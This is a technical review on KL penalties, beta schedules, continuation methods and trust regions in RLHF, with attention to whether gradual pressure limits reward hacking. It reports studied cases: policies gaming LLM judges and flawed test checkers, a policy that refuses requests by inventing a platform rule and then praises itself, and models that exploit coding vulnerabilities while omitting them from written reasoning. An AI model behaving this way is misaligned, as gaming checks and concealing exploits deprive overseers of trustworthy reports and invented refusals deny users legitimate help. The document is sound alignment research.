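Overoptimization in DPO has a partly different cause from overoptimization in ordinary reinforcement learning, because DPO never scores the policy's own unfamiliar responses. Its loss only compares responses that appear in the data. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B equal probability and labelers split evenly between them. The loss then requires the policy to keep A and B equally likely, but it is the same whether each has a probability of 50% or of 1%, with the other 98% going to a response C that nobody has judged. An explicit KL penalty, computed on the policy's own samples, would increase as probability moved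 to C. Overoptimization in DPO is therefore weaker evidence against explicit penalties than the similarity between the DPO and reinforcement learning curves suggests.

Rafailov and colleagues found that under tighter KL budgets, the change in a response's probability depended more closely on its length. They suggest that a policy relies on the simplest features of the data when its capacity is limited, either because it is small or because it must stay near the reference. If the same happens in reinforcement learning, then with a strong early penalty the policy might learn the crudest part of the reward first, which is the opposite of what a gradual schedule should do.

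### Sweeps with newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-model design with language models as judges. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. They then trained policies against the smaller judges with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

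Every policy trained against a judge that scored without reasoning first ended up hacking it. Most reached the training judge's maximum score of 9 while their scores from the gold judge collapsed. Larger judges delayed the hacking but did not prevent it. Liu and colleagues tested KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with their largest non-reasoning judge (14 billion parameters) and an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 policy. Hacking was similar at every weight, so none of them was protective. The sweep compared policies across KL weights rather than at matched KL distances, so it is weaker evidence about whether a penalty can raise the gold score reached at a given distance.

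In the same study, when the training judge reasoned before scoring, a Llama policy eventually earned very high scores from the gold judge as well. It did so by refusing the request, inventing a platform policy that forbade it, and then praising its own refusal. A rising gold score therefore doesn't prove that the true reward is rising, though a falling one is good evidence of hacking.

Two other 2026 studies also found limits to the penalty. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models inside rule systems that contained loopholes, and found that a KL penalty changed the search for loopholes only marginally. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied $\beta$ for a 1-billion-parameter summarization policy. Larger values kept the policy closer to the reference but reduced exploration. The paper's method, which suppresses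 updates where the reward model is unreliable, reached a higher peak gold reward at a moderate divergence. The paper's explanation is that a KL penalty controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

### Effects on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In a preliminary study in June 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a KL penalty can make this reasoning less informative. They trained models on coding problems so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them, in an environment with three known vulnerabilities. The instructions described the vulnerabilities and asked the models not to use them.

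The models learned to exploit the vulnerabilities with or without a KL penalty. With a KL coefficient of 0.02, however, Olmo-3-32b more often exploited a vulnerability without mentioning it in its reasoning, and this held across three random seeds. In a single pair of runs with Qwen-2.5-32b, the penalty raised the share of such unfaithful reasoning from about 70% to almost 100%. The KL term made up only 2–3% of the total loss.

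The penalty probably encourages unfaithful reasoning because it applies to the reasoning itself. The reference policy's reasoning describes honest attempts at the problem, so writing about an exploit increases the divergence. If the model can carry out the exploit without writing about it, leaving that text out lowers the penalty without reducing the reward. When the researchers applied the penalty only to the final code, the rate of unfaithful reasoning fell by about half.

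The same three easy exploits worked on every problem, so these models had little need to reason about them. A model might have to work out a harder exploit in writing. Removing the penalty also has side effects, since the models that hacked openly were about three times as likely to misbehave on separate tests. But the result weakens one argument for starting with a large $\beta$, that it gives developers more time to notice a hack, because a strong penalty may remove written evidence while they are looking for it.

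### Stability and fluency

The more common reasons for keeping a KL penalty have little to do with reward hacking. Training can collapse for numerical reasons even when the reward is sound. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model on mathematics and tested their choices on a 104-billion-parameter model. The software that generates responses and the software that computes updates assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, and without a penalty this gap grew until the reward crashed. A penalty coefficient of only 0.0001, with a reference policy renewed every 400 steps, kept training stable. They dropped the penalty in a later stage, after retraining the base model on shortened versions of its best responses.

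A coefficient ten times as large worked less well for other teams. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), the reward in a run with $\beta = 0.001$ on an arithmetic puzzle still crashed to zero around step 900. According to the paper, the penalty restrains the average change but still lets single responses cause violent updates. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) used the same coefficient when training on responses that were many updates out of date. The run still collapsed, and its best accuracy was lower than without the penalty. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write code for GPUs, reports that $\beta = 0.001$ made the reward level off and that capping the size of each gradient worked better against nonsensical output. Whether a penalty stabilizes a run seems to depend on the cause of the instability.

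*Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues for keeping the penalty in long runs because it preserves the variety of the model's responses and reduces overfitting to spurious reward signals. The paper also observes that the KL term can come to dominate the loss as training continues, and the policy then almost stops learning.

There is a stronger case that a KL penalty preserves fluency. Suppose a policy learns to end every response with ten tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of one in a million under the reference policy. This adds 138 nats to the KL divergence, which at $\beta = 0.02$ gives a penalty of 2.8 units of reward. If the policy instead ends with ten tokens of flattery, each with a probability of one half under the reference policy, it adds 6.9 nats and the penalty is 0.14. A KL penalty is therefore good at blocking exploits that look nothing like ordinary text, such as the stray brackets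 and HTML tags that Ackermann and colleagues saw, but much weaker against exploits that read well.

### Settings where a penalty reduced hacking

In some experiments the penalty did stop the hacking. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on programming problems with a flawed checker. The checker ran a test function that the model could define for itself, so an empty test earned as much as a correct solution. They compared an ordinary KL penalty with one that they applied only to responses the model wrote without its usual system prompt, the standing instruction that told it to act as an expert programmer. Both had a weight of 0.05. Under the training prompt, the results on new problems were:

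| Training | Correct solutions (%) | Reward hacking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 0.0 |
| No penalty | 45.4 | 49.8 |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7 | 0.0 |
| KL penalty without the system prompt | 44.2 | 0.2 |

The ordinary penalty removed the hacking but also more than half of the accuracy gain. The alternative removed nearly all of the hacking and kept most of the gain. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the ranking of the trained models by accuracy is uncertain, but the difference in hacking is far too large to be noise.

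Where the penalty applies may matter as much as how strong it is. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalized changes in the model's predictions for the prompt's own tokens, but not for the response. On three tasks, hacking stayed below 3%, compared with up to 100% in standard training, and accuracy was as good or better. The talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* describes a penalty that uses a different measure of distance. This penalty was derived from a guarantee on true reward and outperformed the usual one.

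When a checker only passes or fails answers, the tilt formula gives one reason an ordinary KL penalty might help. An honest solution and a hack that both pass get the same exponential factor, so the best policy keeps them in the same proportion as the reference policy does. Without a penalty, any mixture of passing answers earns the full reward, and training can drift towards hacks. Whether keeping the reference policy's proportion is good depends on how often that policy hacks. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), one unpenalized run had fewer hacks among its accepted answers than the base model. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 restored the base model's mixture and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

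This reasoning fails for problems that the model cannot solve, because there the hack competes only with wrong answers. In Zhao and colleagues' set-up, a hack earned 3 points more than a failed attempt, and the gap is still at least 2 after GRPO's normal rescaling of rewards within each group. At $\beta = 0.05$, a gap of 2 equals 40 nats, enough for the hack to dominate unless its reference probability was below about one in $10^{17}$. The penalty was therefore probably too weak to outweigh the extra reward from hacking. More likely, it kept the policy from discovering the hack, or from sampling it often enough to learn it, during the run's 200 updates. That would also explain why the UK AISI models hacked despite a penalty, since their instructions already described the vulnerabilities.

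If this is right, lowering $\beta$ later could simply postpone the discovery. But the outcome may depend on what the policy has learned by then. In a summarization experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, a falling $\beta$ beat a fixed one, although periodically replacing the reference policy did better still.

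## Can two runs that end at the same pressure differ because of the route?

In exact theory, two runs that end at the same $\beta$ cannot differ because of the route, since the exponential tilt is the only optimum for that $\beta$, whatever values came before it. The average reward is linear in the response probabilities and the KL divergence is strictly convex in them, so the objective is strictly concave and has a single maximum. Training that runs to convergence reaches that maximum from any starting policy that gives every response some probability.

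For an idealized learner, the schedule matters even less than this suggests. Suppose the learner can set the probability of each response separately, knows every reward exactly, and updates its policy in multiplicative steps of size $\eta$:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\eta\Big[r(y) - \beta_t \log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]\Big)$$

If $\pi_t$ is the tilted policy for pressure $L_t$, then substituting it into this rule gives another tilted policy, with pressure

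$$L_{t+1} = (1-\eta\beta_t)\,L_t + \eta$$

The run starts at the reference policy, where $L_0 = 0$, so every policy it passes through lies on the tilt curve. The schedule only changes how fast the policy moves along that curve. It can't raise the KL-reward frontier at any step.

Such a schedule can still look successful. In the three-response example, true reward peaks at $L \approx 2.84$. With $\eta = 0.1$, a run of 100 steps at a constant $\beta$ of 0.2 ends at $L = 4.34$, where the true reward is 0.13. A run of the same length that holds $\beta$ at 1 for the first 50 steps and then drops it to 0.2 ends at $L = 3.54$, where the true reward is 0.41, about three times as high. But the constant run had almost exactly the same policy at step 61, so annealing only made the policy arrive there later. With enough further steps, both runs would reach $L = 5$ and a true reward of −0.19.

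How long the effect of the route lasts depends on the final $\beta$. Once both runs use the same $\beta$, the difference between their pressures shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\beta$ per step. It halves every 34 steps at $\beta = 0.2$ and about every 3,500 steps at $\beta = 0.002$. At $\beta = 0$ it does not shrink. The uniqueness argument also fails at $\beta = 0$ if several responses share the highest reward, because any mixture of them is then optimal. Many teams train with $\beta$ at or near zero, where the route may matter most.

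### How real training falls short of the optimum

Most runs stop long before they settle, which is enough to produce the difference in the example. Three other departures from the ideal could have a larger effect, because they can move the policy off the tilt curve.

Developers control a network's probabilities only indirectly, by adjusting its weights. Although the objective has one peak as a function of the probabilities, it can have many local peaks and flat stretches as a function of the weights, so two routes may end on different peaks.

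The policy also uses the same weights for every prompt. The tilt formula treats each prompt separately, but a real update made for one prompt changes the answers to others. A habit the policy has learned on many prompts may therefore appear on another prompt, even if training on that prompt alone would never have produced it.

Finally, training uses only the responses it samples, so it can miss a rare exploit unless milder versions lead towards it. The time a run spends at high pressure therefore affects whether it finds an exploit and how many steps remain to reinforce it. Training may also never again sample a good response whose probability has fallen almost to zero, even if a later $\beta$ would favour it.

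### What a fair comparison holds equal

To show that a schedule raises the frontier, an experimenter must compare true reward at equal final KL divergence or equal final proxy reward. Equal final $\beta$ is not enough, as the worked example shows. The same $\beta$ can also produce different KL divergences in models of different sizes. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with a KL penalty remained stable while using only a small KL budget, and the budget varied with model size.

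Matching runs on KL divergence and matching them on proxy reward can give different answers. At equal KL divergence, Gao and colleagues' penalty raised the proxy score but did not change the gold score. At equal proxy reward, the penalized policy has moved less far from the initial policy, so its gold score is higher past the gold-score peak and lower before it. A careful experiment would plot true reward against both KL divergence and proxy reward.

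The experimenter also has to let the constant run stop early. *Rubric Dropout* reports the peak and the late-run average separately, so the effect of stopping early is easy to check. In its science runs, the unmodified method's gold score peaked at 67.5% but averaged 50.4% over steps 400 to 600. Another method could therefore gain about 17 points on the late-run average by staying near that peak, without ever producing a better policy than the unmodified method's best. If developers use a gold model to choose the stopping step, they should use it the same way for both methods.

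Differences in compute and tuning can also bias a comparison. A schedule has at least an initial $\beta$, a final $\beta$ and a rate of change, while a constant run has a single coefficient. If a team tries twenty schedules and one constant value, the best schedule will probably win by luck. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) used a sounder design to compare a new algorithm with PPO. It varied the penalty coefficient and plotted final reward against final KL divergence, using default settings that had been tuned for PPO. The points didn't form a smooth rising curve, which the paper takes as a sign of substantial noise between runs. The plotted reward was the reward model's score, so a similar plot for schedules would need to use true reward instead.

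*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) measured how large this noise can be by training language models on programming problems with known loopholes and recording the step at which at least half of the sampled responses were hacks. Using five runs of a recipe to predict the median step for five more runs of the same recipe gave an average error of 24%. Comparing one scheduled run with one constant run therefore gives very little evidence about which approach is better.

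### Following a solution as the problem changes

The idea that a gradual route might lead to a better result comes from *continuation methods* in optimization. These start with an easy problem, deform it step by step into the hard one, and use the solution at each step as the starting point for the next. Mathematicians call such a deformation a *homotopy*, so the method is also called homotopy path-following.

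*A Theoretical Analysis of Optimization by Gaussian Continuation* (Mobahi and Fisher, 2015) describes the standard version for minimizing a function $f$ with many local minima. It starts with a heavily blurred copy of $f$, usually made by averaging $f$ over a wide Gaussian (a bell-shaped curve), so that only one minimum remains. After finding that minimum, it narrows the Gaussian slightly, moves downhill from the previous solution, and repeats until no blur is left. *On the Link between Gaussian Homotopy Continuation and Convex Envelopes*, also by Mobahi and Fisher, traces the method's use in computer vision back to *graduated non-convexity*, which also began with a simplified problem and gradually restored the difficult one.

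*Deterministic annealing* applies the idea to clustering, which divides data points into groups around movable centres. A point at distance $d$ from a centre belongs to it with a probability proportional to $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. This is the same exponential form as the tilted policy, with $T$ in place of $\beta$ and a uniform reference. At very high temperatures every point belongs equally to every centre, so all the centres sit at the average of the data. *Online Deterministic Annealing for Classification and Clustering* (2021) explains that the centres then split apart at a series of critical temperatures as $T$ falls.

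A small example shows why the route can matter here. Suppose half the data lie at −1 and half at +1, there are two centres, and $d$ is the squared distance. Above $T = 2$, both centres stay at 0. Below it they separate, and by $T = 1$ they are near −0.96 and +0.96. A tiny disturbance as they split determines which centre goes to which side. For fixed centres, the membership probabilities have a unique optimum at each temperature, just as a tilted policy does, so the dependence on the route comes from the centres. All the data points share these centres, much as all prompts share a language model's weights.

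Continuation offers only limited guarantees. Mobahi and Fisher prove that the value it reaches, $f(\hat{x})$, satisfies

$$f(\hat{x}) \;\le\; w_1 f^{\dagger} + w_2\sqrt{\alpha}$$

Here $f^{\dagger}$ is the minimum of the blurred function, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are positive constants that do not depend on $f$. The quantity $\alpha$, called the *optimization complexity*, grows with the amount of fine detail in $f$. A smoother function therefore has a better guarantee, but nothing ensures that the method finds the global minimum. *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems* (2015) proves convergence to a global optimum, but only for a restricted family of functions. *Training Recurrent Neural Networks by Diffusion* (2016) points out that any objective has infinitely many possible easy starting problems and deformations, and that the quality of the result depends critically on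 which ones the designer picks.

Mobahi and Fisher assume that a continuous path of solutions exists, but note that it may not exist or may not be unique. It exists and is unique if the matrix of second derivatives stays invertible along the path, so that the solution never becomes flat in any direction. In the clustering example, this condition fails at $T = 2$, and the method has to nudge the centres apart to continue. A better solution can also appear some distance away while the old one is still a local optimum, and small steps from the old solution won't find it. *Deterministic Annealing Optimization for Witsenhausen's and Related Decentralized Stochastic Control Problems* (2016) found discontinuous transitions in its test cases.

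The exact tilt has no such breaks where it is defined, because each response's probability changes smoothly with $L$. Lowering $\beta$ in a real network moves its weights along a path, and none of these results guarantees that this path is unbroken.

### Curricula and exploration as continuation

Researchers have tested a related idea in *curriculum learning*, where a model sees easy examples first and harder ones later. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) proposed in *Curriculum Learning* that this works as a continuation method, because each change in the mix of examples slightly changes the objective, and the last objective is the one of interest.

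In one experiment, a network with three hidden layers learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. The curriculum began with squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then switched to the full range of shapes. Over 20 random seeds, the best test results came from spending half of the maximum 256 passes through the data on the easy shapes. The settings had been tuned for training without a curriculum, which made the comparison harder for the curriculum. To check that the benefit didn't just come from seeing more examples, another network was trained on both sets mixed together, and it did significantly worse than the one trained with the curriculum.

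They also reported that a curriculum could lower the error on new examples even when the training error was the same. This is the most encouraging precedent for scheduled pressure, which would similarly need to produce more true reward at the same proxy reward. But they couldn't explain the result, and a test set drawn from the target task differs from a reward model that is systematically wrong.

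Later results were less encouraging. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers and found no benefit from curricula in standard training. Starting with easy examples did help when training time was short or the labels were noisy. The benefit in short training may only mean that the model reaches the same result sooner. The result with noisy labels is closer to the case of a flawed reward, but a reward model's errors become more common as the model being trained gets better at finding them, while label noise does not. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found mixed effects rather than a general improvement in language models of 14 to 410 million parameters. One ordering raised accuracy on one grammatical test by about 9 percentage points on average, while another lowered it on a different test by about 14.

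Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021), in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, derived when a curriculum should help in a simple classification model. When the model saw each example once, starting with the easy ones sped up learning but hardly affected where the model ended up. When it trained to convergence on each stage, the curriculum had no effect, because the objective had a single optimum, which only the last stage determined. This is the null argument for schedules of $\beta$ in another setting. The result for examples seen once also depended on tuning. If the network's initial weights were too large, starting with the hard examples worked better.

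A lasting benefit came from changing the objective. The second stage added a penalty for moving away from the first stage's solution, so the final optimum depended on the first stage. This is more like resetting the reference policy than lowering $\beta$, although for an exact learner, repeated resets are equivalent to using a lower $\beta$.

Bolland, Louppe and Ernst (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms Implicitly Optimize by Continuation*, give the closest theoretical link in reinforcement learning between continuation and a falling coefficient. They study policies that choose a continuous action, such as how hard to accelerate. Adding Gaussian noise to the action averages the return over nearby behaviors, which smooths out some local peaks. They show that reducing the noise during training is a continuation method for the underlying noise-free policy. The same applies to reducing an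 entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping actions varied.

In their example, a car must reach the lowest point of a valley using a controller with one adjustable number. Without noise, the return has more than one peak, so an optimizer can get stuck on a poor one. With enough noise, it has only one peak, and a well-chosen schedule of decreasing noise leads to the best controller from any starting value. In *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients*, Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024) distinguish this smoothing from the separate effect that exploration bonuses have on gradient estimates computed from samples.

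An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, so reducing the bonus is a special case of lowering $\beta$. But the smoothing argument doesn't carry over to language models. The formal results assume Gaussian policies whose average action is a linear function of the parameters plus a constant. Also, a language model's reference policy is far from uniform and puts most of its probability on fluent, ordinary text, so a strong penalty narrows the range of responses the model tries, whereas an entropy bonus would widen it.

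### A better optimum of the wrong objective

When the final objective is a flawed proxy reward, a continuation method that works well may only produce more reward hacking, depending on the shape of the exploit.

Consider a proxy reward that depends on one number describing the policy. It has a hill of height 1 and width 1 at position 0, which represents honest improvement, and a hill of height 2 at position 4, which represents an exploit. A Gaussian hill with height $h$ and width $w$, blurred by a Gaussian of width $s$, has a height of

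$$\frac{h\,w}{\sqrt{w^2+s^2}}$$

Suppose first that the exploit is narrow, with a width of 0.05. With $s = 1$, its blurred height is only 0.10, compared with 0.71 for the honest hill. A method that starts from a heavy blur will follow the honest hill and finish at a proxy reward of 1. It misses a peak twice as high, which is a failure of optimization but is the outcome the designers wanted.

If the exploit has a width of 1, its blurred height is 1.41, so continuation leads to it. Plain hill-climbing from a starting point near 0 would have stayed on the honest hill, so in this case the gradual method causes hacking that the cruder one would have avoided.

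In language models, a specific string that a reward model happens to overrate is like the narrow exploit. A bias toward length or flattery is like the wide one, because many responses are already a little long or flattering and a policy can increase either trait in small steps. Gradual pressure may therefore offer some protection against rare, isolated exploits but none against broad biases.

However, lowering $\beta$ weakens a pull towards a policy the developers already have, rather than blurring the reward. The counterpart of a hill's width is a response's probability under the reference policy, which the exact optimum takes into account at every $\beta$. As the pressure rises, the exact optimum moves to the response with the highest proxy reward, however rare it was at the start. A real run avoids a rare exploit only because it doesn't sample it, or because the changes that lead to it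 look unrewarding along the way. This protection comes from incomplete optimization, so better training methods would weaken it.

Gradual pressure can help under narrower conditions. The policy has to reach a region with high true reward early and then stay there, either because it gets stuck or because the developers stop training or hold the pressure constant. Continuation theory gives no reason to expect either condition to hold, since it was built to keep optimizers from getting stuck.

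### Equal proxy reward, different hacking

*Wrong the Same Way*, by Li, Pandey and Chen, shows that the route can change how much a policy hacks even when the final proxy reward is the same. They chose a problem small enough to compute the whole policy exactly at every step. Each of the 64 prompts was a multiplication of two numbers from 2 to 9, and the policy, a transformer with 101,706 parameters, answered with one of 100 two-digit strings.

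For each prompt, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. In some runs each prompt had its own wrong answer, and in others groups of prompts shared one, up to all 64 prompts sharing the same one. Every version of the checker had the same number of false acceptances, so an audit that only counted errors would have rated all the versions equally.

Li, Pandey and Chen measure hacking by the *hack fraction*, the share of accepted probability that falls on the wrong answer, averaged over prompts. It can't change at the exact penalized optimum, because the tilt keeps equally rewarded answers in their original ratio at every $\beta$. They confirmed numerically that 400 exact multiplicative updates left it unchanged.

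Ordinary training did change it. The starting model had a true accuracy of 44% and a hack fraction of about 0.13. They trained it for 400 steps without a KL penalty, using the Adam optimizer and ten random seeds per setting. The average changes in hack fraction were:

| Learning rate | Error accepted on one prompt | Error accepted on all prompts | Final proxy reward (all prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
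| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 | 0.997 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 | 1.000 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 | 1.000 |

For the error accepted everywhere, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003 both produced a perfect proxy reward from the same kind of starting model, with the same checker and number of steps. The hack fraction rose by 0.6 on average at 0.003, with increases in all ten seeds, but barely changed on average at 0.001. The smaller change is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.050 and increases in only five of the ten seeds. Training diverged at a still larger learning rate.

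The explanation is partly that the prompts share weights. Suppose the policy gives a wrong answer the same probability on every prompt, and that learning on one prompt carries over equally to all the others. Let $V$ be the share of responses that the checker currently accepts. Training compares each reward with this average, so a prompt that accepts the error pushes it up in proportion to $1-V$, and a prompt that rejects it pushes it down in proportion to $V$. If a fraction $u$ of prompts accepts it, the net push is

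$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

The error therefore spreads while the fraction of prompts that accept it exceeds the current pass rate, and declines afterwards. The pass rate started at about 0.475, so by this formula an error accepted on 60% of prompts would spread at first and decline once the policy passed more than 60% of the time. If only one prompt accepts an error, the other 63 work against it throughout. When Li, Pandey and Chen gave every prompt its own copy of the network, the number of prompts that shared an error no longer made a difference. They caution that the formula covers only one effect of sharing, and that others are about as large.

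A schedule that keeps the pass rate low for longer also prolongs the phase in which widely accepted errors become more common. This complicates the case for starting gently, although the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference mixture during that phase.

Policy-gradient training can also change the mixture on a single prompt, without any sharing. Between two accepted answers, an ordinary gradient step favours the one that is already more probable, and this advantage fades as the pass rate approaches 1. If the correct answer is more probable when strong optimization begins, it tends to stay that way. This may be a reason to build up honest skill first, but a KL penalty alone does not make the correct answer more probable than the other, because the optimum under that penalty keeps the two answers in their original ratio.

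Keeping the original ratio can lower accuracy. For the error accepted on one prompt, unpenalized training at a learning rate of 0.001 suppressed the error and reached a true accuracy of 0.978. With $\beta = 0.3$, the hack fraction returned to its starting value and accuracy was 0.821. The constant penalty therefore removed a useful side effect of training. It is unknown whether a falling $\beta$ would have recovered this effect, because all of these runs used a fixed $\beta$ or none.

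The experiment refutes the claim that the final proxy reward determines the amount of hacking, but it doesn't establish that increasing pressure gradually is safer. Slower learning went with less hacking, but the runs in the table are matched only on proxy reward, and the slower runs may also have stayed closer to the starting model. The researchers taught the model the accepted errors before reinforcement learning began, so the policy never had to discover an exploit. It also had only two digits to write, so it couldn't develop an exploit gradually.

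### The order of training problems in coding models

SimHack uses a more realistic setting. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems, in 325 runs covering 33 training recipes. The recipes differed in model size, learning rate, the number of responses sampled per problem, and the order of the problems. Models that started from the same policy began to hack at very different times under different recipes. Sampling more responses per problem reliably made hacking take over sooner, but a higher initial rate of hacking did not.

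They fitted a simple simulator to a few of these runs and used it to search for better orderings of the same problems. They then confirmed in real training runs that changing only the order in this way allowed 96.6% more training before hacks made up half of the responses, and also improved performance on the task itself.

But the ordering closest to a classic curriculum, from easy problems to hard ones, made hacking worse. One possible reason is that it groups the hard problems at the end, where the model rarely earns reward without hacking. Increasing the pressure just as the problems become too hard for the model could have the same effect.

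The runs varied the order of the problems and several other settings, but not a KL coefficient, so they are only indirect evidence about lowering $\beta$. The experiments measured when hacking took over and left the loopholes open. A better ordering gives developers more steps of honest training, which is valuable if they stop before hacking takes over.

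## What do trust regions guarantee when the reward is wrong?

Trust-region methods guarantee steady improvement in the reward used for training, but not in the true reward when the two differ. Even so, they have the best-developed theory of how to change a policy gradually. The original method, from numerical optimization, also included a test that the reinforcement learning versions dropped.

### The original method and its test

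A trust-region method improves a complicated function by working with a simple local model of it, usually a quadratic that has the same value and slope at the current point. The method finds the model's best point within a fixed radius, evaluates the real function there, and computes

$$\rho = \frac{\text{actual gain}}{\text{predicted gain}}$$

The usual version shrinks the radius if the ratio is below 1/4, enlarges it if the ratio is above 3/4 and the step reached the edge of the region, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the function got worse, the method returns to the old point and tries a shorter step.

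This schedule depends on measurement, because the permitted step grows only after the model has accurately predicted a real gain. The method also rebuilds the model at every new point so that its slope is correct there. Unless that slope is zero, a short enough step brings the ratio of actual to predicted gain close to 1, so shrinking the radius eventually produces an improvement.

### From policy iteration to PPO

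In reinforcement learning, the goal is to increase the policy's expected total reward, $J(\pi)$. The local model, $\hat{J}(\pi)$, estimates how much more reward the new policy's choices would bring in the situations the old policy encounters. This estimate is wrong to the extent that the new choices lead to different situations.

Kakade and Langford proposed *conservative policy iteration* in 2002 to keep this error small. Their method finds the policy that looks best under the local model, then mixes a small share $\alpha$ of it into the old policy. They proved that the model overestimates the new policy's reward by at most a constant times $\alpha^2$. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result from mixtures to arbitrary new policies:

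$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; \hat{J}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{4A\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest *total variation distance* (the amount of probability moved from some actions to others) between the two policies in any situation. $A$ is the largest advantage, meaning the most by which a single action can be better or worse than the old policy's average. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The correction depends on $\alpha^2$ because the local model correctly accounts for the first action on which the policies disagree, and is wrong only if they disagree again later.

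The right-hand side, evaluated at the old policy, equals that policy's expected reward. A policy that maximizes the right-hand side therefore has at least as high an expected reward as the old one, so repeating the step never lowers expected reward. Since $\alpha^2$ is at most the KL divergence, a penalty on KL gives the same guarantee.

The bound can guarantee an improvement only for tiny steps, below about 0.000026 nats when $\gamma = 0.99$ and $A = 1$. The constant is then 39,600, so the bound subtracts 396 for a step of 0.01 nats, while the local model can predict a gain of at most 20. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a limit on the average KL divergence per update, which they set to 0.01 in their robot experiments. Simulated robots learned to hop and walk with the resulting algorithm, TRPO, but never learned gaits that moved forward with a version that used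 a fixed penalty coefficient. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves a cap on how much reward one update can lose when steps are limited in this way, which is weaker than a guarantee of improvement.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) simplifies this further. Its method, PPO, computes the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities and uses clipping to remove any incentive to move the ratio outside a fixed range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no restraint.

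They also tested a KL penalty with an adjustable coefficient. After each update, the algorithm measures the KL divergence between the old and new policies. It halves the coefficient if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5, and doubles it if the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target. The best adaptive setting scored 0.74, compared with 0.72 for the best fixed coefficient. This rule resembles the classical one, but it responds to how far the policy moved, not to whether the predicted gain was real.

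*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that clipping has the same gradient as a KL penalty whose coefficient varies by sample and jumps at the edge of the permitted range. However, *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) points out that without a KL term, PPO's objective is not generally a lower bound on performance, so the proof of improvement does not apply. The theory therefore does not explain Gao and colleagues' observation that PPO's own step limit seemed to reduce overoptimization.

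The theory is simpler but less useful for language models. If a whole response counts as one action and doesn't affect the next prompt, there are no later situations for the local model to mispredict. $\gamma$ is then effectively zero, the correction disappears, and the local model is exact at any distance. Limiting the step still helps with two problems unrelated to errors in the reward. Training estimates the gain from a limited number of the old policy's responses, and the estimate becomes noisier as the new policy moves away from the old one. The limit also protects against abrupt changes to shared network weights.

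### A ratio test for true reward

These proofs refer only to the supplied reward. If a developer supplied the true reward with its sign reversed, the theorem would guarantee that the true reward never rises.

TRPO starts with the longest step that its approximations allow and shortens it until the local model predicts a gain and the KL divergence is within the limit. Schulman and colleagues report that without this search, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined performance. But the search never compares the predicted gain with the actual gain, even on the proxy reward. A developer could easily add that comparison by scoring fresh responses with the reward model, but it would only show whether the proxy reward had gone up.

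A faithful version of the classical trust-region test would treat the reward model as the local model and true reward as the function being optimized. After each stage of training, people or a trusted gold model would label fresh responses from the policies before and after that stage. The limit on policy change would loosen only if the gain measured from these labels was at least three-quarters of the gain in proxy reward.

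The three-response example from earlier shows how this would work. Suppose that a run follows the tilt curve, starts with a step of one unit of pressure, and doubles or halves the step according to the test:

| Step in $L$ | Proxy gain | True gain | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.89 | accept, double the step |
| 1 to 3 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.43 | accept, keep the step |
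| 3 to 5 | 0.71 | −0.68 | −0.95 | reject, halve the step |
| 3 to 4 | 0.37 | −0.22 | −0.59 | reject, halve the step |

Every later attempt fails too, because true reward peaks at $L \approx 2.84$. The run stays at $L = 3$ with a true reward of 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.49. A schedule without the test would have continued to $L = 5$, where true reward is −0.19. The test acts as a stopping rule, and it works because of the labels. It doesn't raise the KL-reward frontier here, since every policy in the run lies on the same curve.

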